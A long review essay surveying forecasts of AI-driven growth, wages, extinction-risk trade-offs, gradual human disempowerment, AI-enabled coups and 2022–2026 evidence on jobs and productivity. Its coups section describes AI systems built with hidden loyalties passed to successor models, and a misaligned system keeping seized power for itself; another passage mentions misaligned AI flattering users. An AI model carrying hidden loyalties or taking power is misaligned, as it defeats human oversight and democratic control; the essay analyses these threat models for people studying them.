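The best-known dispute over numbers began in 2024, when the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He added up the savings on tasks that AI seemed likely to take over in that time. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel challenged some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti report. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since neither covered AI that does its own research. The values of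 m/b, the elasticity and the price of computing are also in dispute, and more data could narrow them down.

Data on past growth can't show how much work AI will eventually be able to do. People might keep some tasks because robots stay clumsy, some because AI is too unreliable to leave unsupervised, and some because customers want a human being. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Even a perfect mind would face physical limits. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations little room to improve. They add that an AI may be better at fishing without increasing the number of fish in the pond.

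Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine such objections and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They put the chance of such growth this century at about even if AI arrives that can do most or all work. Many of the inputs are their own judgement, such as the guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of tasks. Even their pessimistic case, in which a quarter of tasks stay with people and the elasticity is only a third, multiplies output by eight. The speed of that rise matters as much as its size, because it means growth of 23% a year over a decade but about 5% a year over forty years.

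Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users try out such assumptions on a website. It links three models. The first turns investment into computing power and better algorithms, the second turns these into a growing share of tasks that AI can do, and the third calculates production, saving and new investment in AI. Building chip factories too fast costs extra, which slows the loop, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. Workers who lose their tasks either move smoothly to others or leave the labour force for good. GATE helps users see which assumption drives a forecast. However, it assumes that more computing power brings more automation, along a fixed list of tasks, and doesn't distinguish physical from mental work. It therefore provides no evidence on whether enough computing power would let AI do an electrician's job well.

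### Wages and labour's share of income

Workers don't automatically gain from growth. Average pay is output per worker times labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers instead of to the owners of capital. If output per worker rose tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, average pay would not change.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. It raises that share by moving tasks from people to machines. But it also makes what the machines produce cheaper, so people spend a smaller part of their income on it, as they have with food, and this lowers capital's share. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.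 If automation is much faster, capital's share approaches 100%.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also leaves people some work but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and growth then comes from adding more computers. Much of today's work may never be automated because, in Fortune's (2026) account of his argument, it isn't important enough to bother replacing. Employers needn't pay a person more than the computing power to do the same job would cost, so wages settle at about that level and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Many people could therefore keep their jobs in an economy that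 hardly depended on them, whereas workers in Aghion and colleagues' simulation do well because the economy can't manage without the tasks they keep.

In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and new capital, which makes the remaining workers more productive. Wages may rise indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if machines eventually do everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their baseline AGI scenario, in which full automation takes 20 years and wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in such an economy might see their pay rise for several years just before the collapse, so rising pay would be poor evidence that no collapse was coming.

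The income that workers lose may go to the owners of physical capital, such as factories and machines, rather than to AI companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that AI has only a limited effect on how income is divided while it remains a tool, because human thinking is still the scarce input. Once AI no longer needs human thinking, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and both wages and payments for AI services shrink relative to the income of capital owners. If AI systems came to control their own earnings, the growth would no longer benefit people.

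### Growth weighed against extinction

A few economists have asked whether very fast growth would be worth a risk of human extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf whether to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. The AI could eventually raise economic growth to 20 to 30% a year, about as fast as computing power has grown, or it could kill everyone, either immediately or later.

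How much extinction risk is worth accepting for the wealth AI could bring depends on how much good extra wealth can do. As a simplified example, suppose that life now is worth 100 points, extinction is worth 0, and unlimited wealth could raise the value of life to 125 at most. A gamble with a 10% chance of extinction is then worth 112.5 on average, and one with a 20% chance is worth exactly 100, so the planner should refuse any risk above 20%, however much wealth AI would create. With realistic caution about risk, Growiec and Prettner's planner would spend a great deal to make AI safer, and would often prefer not to build it at all if some danger of extinction remained. This can change only if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

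Their model assumes that a single AI takes over irreversibly, and they rely on other people's guesses for the size of the risk. The model can therefore be used to estimate how valuable it would be to avoid a given risk, but not whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider less extreme dangers and reach a milder conclusion. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they find that a society may do best to adopt a new technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them.

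### Politics, war and other missing pieces

In GATE, a benevolent planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of maximising everyone's consumption. The model has no elections, no rival states and no companies that profit from keeping others out. The planner would never start a war or spend the proceeds of growth on weapons. Epoch AI chose this set-up partly to avoid arbitrary guesses about how AI markets will work, which is sensible, but it means the model can't show who would hold power in a much richer economy.

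Regulation gets more attention, though usually as an obstacle that growth will overcome. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the textile machinery that Britain tried to keep from other countries. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and skilled workers, until Parliament lifted the bans. The comparison works for rules meant to stop a technology from spreading, but it is less convincing for rules about how a country uses the technology itself. For example, a law that required a doctor to approve every prescription would reserve one task for humans, and in a bottleneck model one such task can hold back a whole industry.

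*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that recent models assume automated work turns into economic value without friction. Output figures also mostly miss some large benefits. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on work by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the bottleneck model above, suggests that longer and healthier lives might matter more than any gain in output.

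Economic output could also be a poor warning of danger. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so growth statistics could not contradict his forecast beforehand. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its dangers forward. Faster growth requires AI to improve nearly every step in production, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at programming but ordinary at everything else might add little to national output and still be able to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

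## Arguments that people could lose influence over their institutions

Growth models usually assume that somebody will spend the proceeds on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that real economies and governments serve people because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI could end that need, and people might then slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture.

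### The case for gradual disempowerment

The argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because nothing runs without human work and cooperation.
3. AI will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that keep people involved will lose to rivals that don't.
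4. As institutions come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
5. Influence lost in one institution makes it harder to keep influence in the others.

According to this argument, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect important decisions. This could happen just because managers, officials and consumers keep doing what benefits them at the time, without a sudden leap in AI or a system that seeks power.

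The strength of the argument depends largely on how far people's usefulness explains the way they are treated now. Kulveit thinks it explains most of it (*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, 2025). The argument also concludes that disempowerment could be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic means to restore it. The five premises give reasons to expect a loss, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody could reverse it.

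### Workers and owners

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has long been about 60%. Companies profit by supplying what people want to buy with their wages. If AI takes over the work, people lose those wages and the influence they gave them over what companies produce. They also lose the ability to put pressure on employers by striking.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand work and decisions to AI, even if managers would rather keep people involved. A firm whose staff check every purchase and investment will be slower than one that leaves these to AI. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, with few equivalent costs for AI. Expectations can speed up the shift, because if students think AI will take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers then have little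 choice but to use AI. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but make fewer of the decisions. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their wages and still keep their wealth. By default, humans own the machines and receive their earnings, which they can have AI invest for them. Governments can tax anything that AI systems do earn. Competition doesn't force anyone to give AI property either, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

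This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it doesn't apply to people who own nothing except their ability to work. Davidson himself expects wealth to become far more concentrated. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and those without a wage would have nothing else to live on if enforcement failed. Even people whose property is secure may lose power during rapid change. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost power to industrialists.

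People may also keep working. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI, includes the view that people will move into jobs directing and checking AI, while growth raises demand for work with a human touch. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that many economists expect new jobs to appear, as they did after industrialisation, but many AI researchers expect AI to replace workers rapidly.

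But in Restrepo's model, many people keep working in an economy that hardly depends on them. A strike by such workers would achieve little, so high employment wouldn't refute the argument. A better test is whether workers can still win concessions in industries where AI does most of the work. If they can, and labour's share of income holds up, the economic part of the argument looks wrong. It looks stronger if that share falls while companies let AI make more of their large spending decisions.

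### Taxpayers, soldiers and voters

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, see this need as a main reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they may refuse to follow orders.

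If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less when its citizens were poor or angry. Autonomous weapons would refuse orders only if someone designed them to, and AI surveillance might let police stop a protest before it started. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar shift within armed forces, as commanders replace people with faster and cheaper machines. It raises the question of whether such machines could allow the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war, and suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their enemies keep people in control.

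Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a "permanent underclass" could not last in a working democracy, because citizens would still have votes. Barak points out that neither major American party has many free-market purists and that voters in both distrust AI, so widespread hardship would force a response. Kulveit and colleagues, however, fear that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

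British history supports both sides of the argument. Tax officials still work in the king's name, though he has no say in what they collect, so formal power can long outlast real power. But the monarchy's loss of power included events that nobody at the time could have missed, such as the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II.

AI might also help citizens use the power they have. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary people to have strong AI for checking on the government. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents in which an official hopes to hide wrongdoing. Its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so agencies might let it see secrets they would never show to a person. Such tools would make abuses easier to find, but a government that didn't need its citizens could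 still ignore the findings. Barak adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI.

### The comparison with oil states

Several governments live mainly on oil revenue, though none lives mainly on AI revenue yet. Political scientists call these oil-funded governments rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when rulers don't depend on taxpayers. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers there have spent oil money on health care, subsidies and public jobs while allowing little opposition. The Gulf monarchies better illustrate how people can live comfortably but have little political say.

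*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. An earlier paper, however, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008), found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. It compared each country with its own past, whereas many previous studies had compared countries with one another, which makes it hard to separate the effect of oil from other differences between, say, Kuwait and Denmark.

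Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change*. They argue that oil began to block transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started collecting the profits themselves. In the published version of his review, Ross (2018) reports that most studies are consistent with a resource curse but that scholars disagree considerably about how it works.

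If Andersen and Ross are right, a country's AI wealth matters less than whether its rulers receive the money directly. Their evidence is also more about dictatorships surviving than democracies failing. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. On the other hand, oil only replaces taxes. Saudi rulers still need soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace those as well, so the danger from AI could be greater than the danger from oil. Oil states are moderate evidence that rulers who don't need taxpayers can resist demands for democracy longer, but hardly any evidence that an established democracy would decay. Stronger evidence would be a democracy that came to live on AI revenue, then got away with cutting schools or voting rights against the wishes of most voters.

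### Audiences

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and works that compete to spread. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems also create ideas and pass them on, an idea can spread without benefiting people.

Their small early example is from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

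Davidson replies that people with money will still decide which culture is profitable, and that people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly while others would copy those who were thriving. However, culture also shapes what people buy and whom they admire, so consumer choices are not an independent check on it.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". If AI gradually changed people's values, they would judge the result by their new values and might feel no loss. This could happen, but the theory is hard to falsify because both complaints and contentment would fit it. A fair test has to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether people later regret what AI led them to do.

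In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and the other severe problems were rarer. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

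Users liked these conversations more than average, which is consistent with *Memetic Capture*. But some who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own, so people sometimes notice the effect. The study measured risks to individuals, so it doesn't show whether a whole society is losing control of its culture.

### How losses might spread, and who might resist

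Governments regulate companies, and public opinion constrains both, which can help them correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same links can also do damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI took most jobs and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

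Losses can therefore spread, but the same links might help people regain influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition and open conflict. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence gradually without resisting, though not to expect their resistance to succeed.

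Davidson doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves lose power. He argues that they are few enough to make deals, that they would have AI advisers to warn them, and that a slow process would leave them time to act. He accepts that everyone might lose power even if AI did what its makers intended, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend).

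Even with a warning, countries would still face pressure to compete, because one that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Davidson also sketches a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, hundreds of firms sell slightly misaligned AI, customers prefer products that flatter them, and people adopt beliefs that excuse handing over more control.

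Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of legislation. These would measure how much people delegate, but people can delegate without losing influence. A client with a good lawyer, for example, may get more of what she wants. Attempts to take decisions back would be more informative. The argument that people will lose influence irreversibly would weaken each time voters or owners reclaimed a task that AI had handled badly, and strengthen if such attempts kept failing despite broad support.

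### Seizure of power by a few people

Somebody could also take people's influence from them quickly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's help. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to join in or stand aside, which soldiers in established democracies rarely do. The report considers AI that surpasses top experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

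With such AI, a head of state could insist that the army's machines obey him personally. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass that loyalty on to later generations and eventually to weapons. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack an army's robots or secretly build a private force.

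People attempting a coup might not need to control much of the army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some cases a few battalions were enough because other forces didn't intervene. A president with much better AI than anyone else might not need force at all. He could use the AI to plan campaigns, find gaps in the constitution and prosecute opponents selectively, and AI systems serving as officials would never resign in protest.

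The same tools could produce lock-in, where a ruler's regime and values last indefinitely. Strikes achieve little against a government with a machine workforce, and the ruler could replace even close allies. Human dictators die, and their successors sometimes change course, but AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. If the coup took place in the country that led the world in AI, it could eventually affect every other country. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

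A lead in AI may not last long enough for a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will catch up. That would make exclusive access harder to keep, although small groups could then disrupt a country more easily, which is still far short of ruling it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, notes that plotters would also have to trust AI to seize power when they couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system might keep the power for itself.

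Forethought recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, that armed forces buy from several developers, and that independent auditors search for hidden loyalties in AI systems. It also recommends that AI refuse illegal orders. Barak thinks refusal is a poor main defence, because an AI in a classified facility can't talk to a neighbour or read the news, and may lack the information to recognise that an order is part of a plot.

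No such coup has happened yet, but this is weak evidence against the danger because the report assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The danger would look greater if armies put large robot forces under one person's command, or if a developer had a model far ahead of its rivals' and kept it for internal use. It would look smaller if rivals kept closing such gaps within months, and if auditors reliably found loyalties that testers had planted in AI models.

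### A century of research in a decade

People might also keep formal control but have too little time to use it well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

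MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause a speed-up of this size. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing training computation more than tenfold a year. If developers used that gain to run equally able models with less computation, and their stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI systems they could run as researchers would grow about 25-fold a year.

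They expect growth in AI training to slow as it meets limits such as power supply, but they still calculate that AI research effort could multiply by 100 billion over a decade, or a little over tenfold a year. They think it is about as likely as not that AI will improve its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, which would raise growth to about fortyfold a year. If AI already did as much research as all people combined, and its contribution then grew tenfold in a year, total research effort would rise to about five and a half times its earlier level.

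These figures measure research effort, and discoveries may grow more slowly than effort does. Ideas become harder to find, and some experiments take years no matter how many researchers plan them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 fit that expectation, but they are weak evidence that AI will bring a century's worth of progress in medicine or engineering.

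Institutions may also be less rigid than the argument assumes. One of its examples of delay is the American drug regulator, whose advisers met almost a month after a company announced its Covid vaccine results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. Yet the regulator authorised that vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery. Barak contrasts the quick reaction to Covid with the slow reaction to climate change, and worries that AI may be more like climate change because its dangers could be gradual and politically contested. MacAskill and Moorhouse would be right to worry if new weapons and medicines arrived several times faster while laws and treaties took as long as ever. There would be less reason for concern if governments learned to decide faster, or if large amounts of AI research produced few usable technologies.

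### Many smaller failures at once

Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, no single cause will explain it. He calls this scenario a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

His example begins with job losses that the public blames on AI. Opposition slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and AI companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security work. Rumours spread about what the hidden systems can do, and China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side strikes first because it believes it has a large but temporary advantage.

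Each step in Barak's scenario is plausible, but the whole chain could still be improbable. If there are seven steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the chain has about an 8% chance of happening. This doesn't count against his general idea, because he offers the chain as only one path among many. A bigger difficulty is that almost any disaster involving AI could count as a "hot mess". The mechanism, wild swings between restricting AI and rushing it into use, is easier to test than the outcome. The scenario would become less likely if governments responded to several accidents or waves of layoffs with measured changes in policy.

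The example also shows how reducing one risk can increase another. Restricting new models after a terrorist attack is a sensible precaution against the next one, but it gives a few officials and executives the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

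## What the use of AI up to 2026 shows

Most arguments about radical disruption concern AI that could replace people in nearly all their work. Nobody has built such a system yet, but much of the world already uses AI, and researchers have begun to measure its effects on jobs, the economy, mathematics and friendship.

### How many people use AI

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 (Tech.eu, "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman", October 2025). OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users ("DevDay 2026 Recap", September 2026). AI has reached people much faster than electric motors reached factories, though opening a website is much easier than rebuilding a plant.

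Use at work is less common and varies widely by industry. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) cites Statistics Canada figures showing that 35.9% of workers in Canada used generative AI in their jobs during the year to March 2026. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in accommodation and food services. HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* gives 17% for September 2024 and 30% for July 2025. Growth may therefore be slowing, unless the surveys asked about different periods.

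In jobs such as medicine and engineering, where AI is more likely to assist people than to replace them, workers aged 15 to 24 were less likely to use it (39.1%) than those aged 25 to 54 (56.9%), according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. All these figures include people who used AI only occasionally, so they are a poor measure of how much work it does.

### Fewer openings for beginners

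The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll processor ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first had to decide which jobs AI might affect. Economists do this by scoring each occupation's "exposure". A widely used set of scores comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much language models could speed up the tasks in each job. A high score means that AI could do or assist much of the work, but it doesn't show whether employers use AI or whether it would replace the worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests that hand over a whole task from those in which the person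 and the AI work together.

They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

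Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. Basic pay hardly changed with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the exposed jobs.

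Although the gap is large for the people affected, it is small relative to the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have reduced the number of jobs in the sample by only about 1%.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

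Hiring can drop sharply while the number of jobs stays the same, because firms need fewer replacements when fewer people leave. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so the drop in hiring doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs disappeared each year. Bergeaud and colleagues found that firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Young people may still be harmed, because those looking for a first job depend on vacancies.

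Canadian studies give more reason to doubt that AI is responsible. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026).

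Young Canadians are nevertheless having trouble finding work. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had growing difficulty getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, but it measured this change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

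A general slump in hiring could explain falls in both exposed and unexposed jobs. It explains the gap between them in the United States less easily, because comparing them removes anything that affects both equally. But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides exposure.

### What else could explain the American gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for one rival explanation at a time. The ranges below are calculated from their published margins of error.

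| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | -1 to 19 |
| All three together | 8 | -3 to 19 |

The rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, is a weak explanation for the gap. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain it.

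Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that earlier studies may have attributed the effects of remote work to AI. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that, across 683 occupations, the rankings by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Used alone, the two rankings predict the decline about equally well. The French exposure scores build in some of this overlap because they take account of whether a job requires someone to be physically present.

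The two American studies reach different answers partly because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data. The payroll data also show a gap among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Adjusting for education changes the gap the most, and the change is difficult to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller gap of 9 points is more accurate. But language models are especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach. If that is why graduates are struggling, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

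Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since the mid-2020 peak only reversed that boom. The other 17 points came after exposed jobs had returned to their normal position in late 2022. This further decline continued for more than three years, longer than a simple return to normal would last.

The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but 2 points in a national household survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at small firms that ADP doesn't cover.

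The best evidence that AI plays some part is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude, and didn't fall in the same way where they mostly work alongside it. Workers over 40 did slightly better in those jobs. Remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern. Together, the pattern and the French figures make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs. The size of the effect is much less certain, and 19% is probably too high for the American economy as a whole.

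### Output per hour and labour's share of income

Growth in output per hour should speed up if AI is making the whole economy much more productive, but it has not visibly done so in the United States. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics ("Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...", November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

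A modest effect could still be hidden in this figure. If people used AI for 5% of their working hours and got 30% more done in those hours, total output per hour would be 1.5% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. Ordinary swings in investment or the mix of industries can easily have as large an effect.

Firms themselves also report modest gains. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, conducted between February and April. Of firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI. Only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all firms of that size, had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it, cited by 38% of firms. Firms expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in employment over the next three years, but those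 still investing in AI have a reason to be optimistic about it.

Labour's share of income has moved further. Pay and benefits for American employees were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which may be the first year below half since records began in 1929 ("Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...", International Business Times, December 2026). This measure is lower than the 60% that economists often quote, partly because it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

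Restrepo's model predicts a fall in labour's share of income, which would be a warning sign under the argument for gradual disempowerment. But the share was falling long before generative AI, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. The AI boom can lower the share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips earn very large profits with few employees. The finding that basic pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI is also evidence against the idea that AI is already pushing wages down. If labour's share fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, that would be stronger evidence that AI is lowering it.

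Neither figure can yet be attributed to AI with any confidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains why even the direction of the overall effect on jobs is uncertain. AI can take over a worker's tasks, but higher productivity can also raise demand for what a firm sells, which may lead it to hire more people.

### Mathematics after AI

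Change has gone furthest in research mathematics. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

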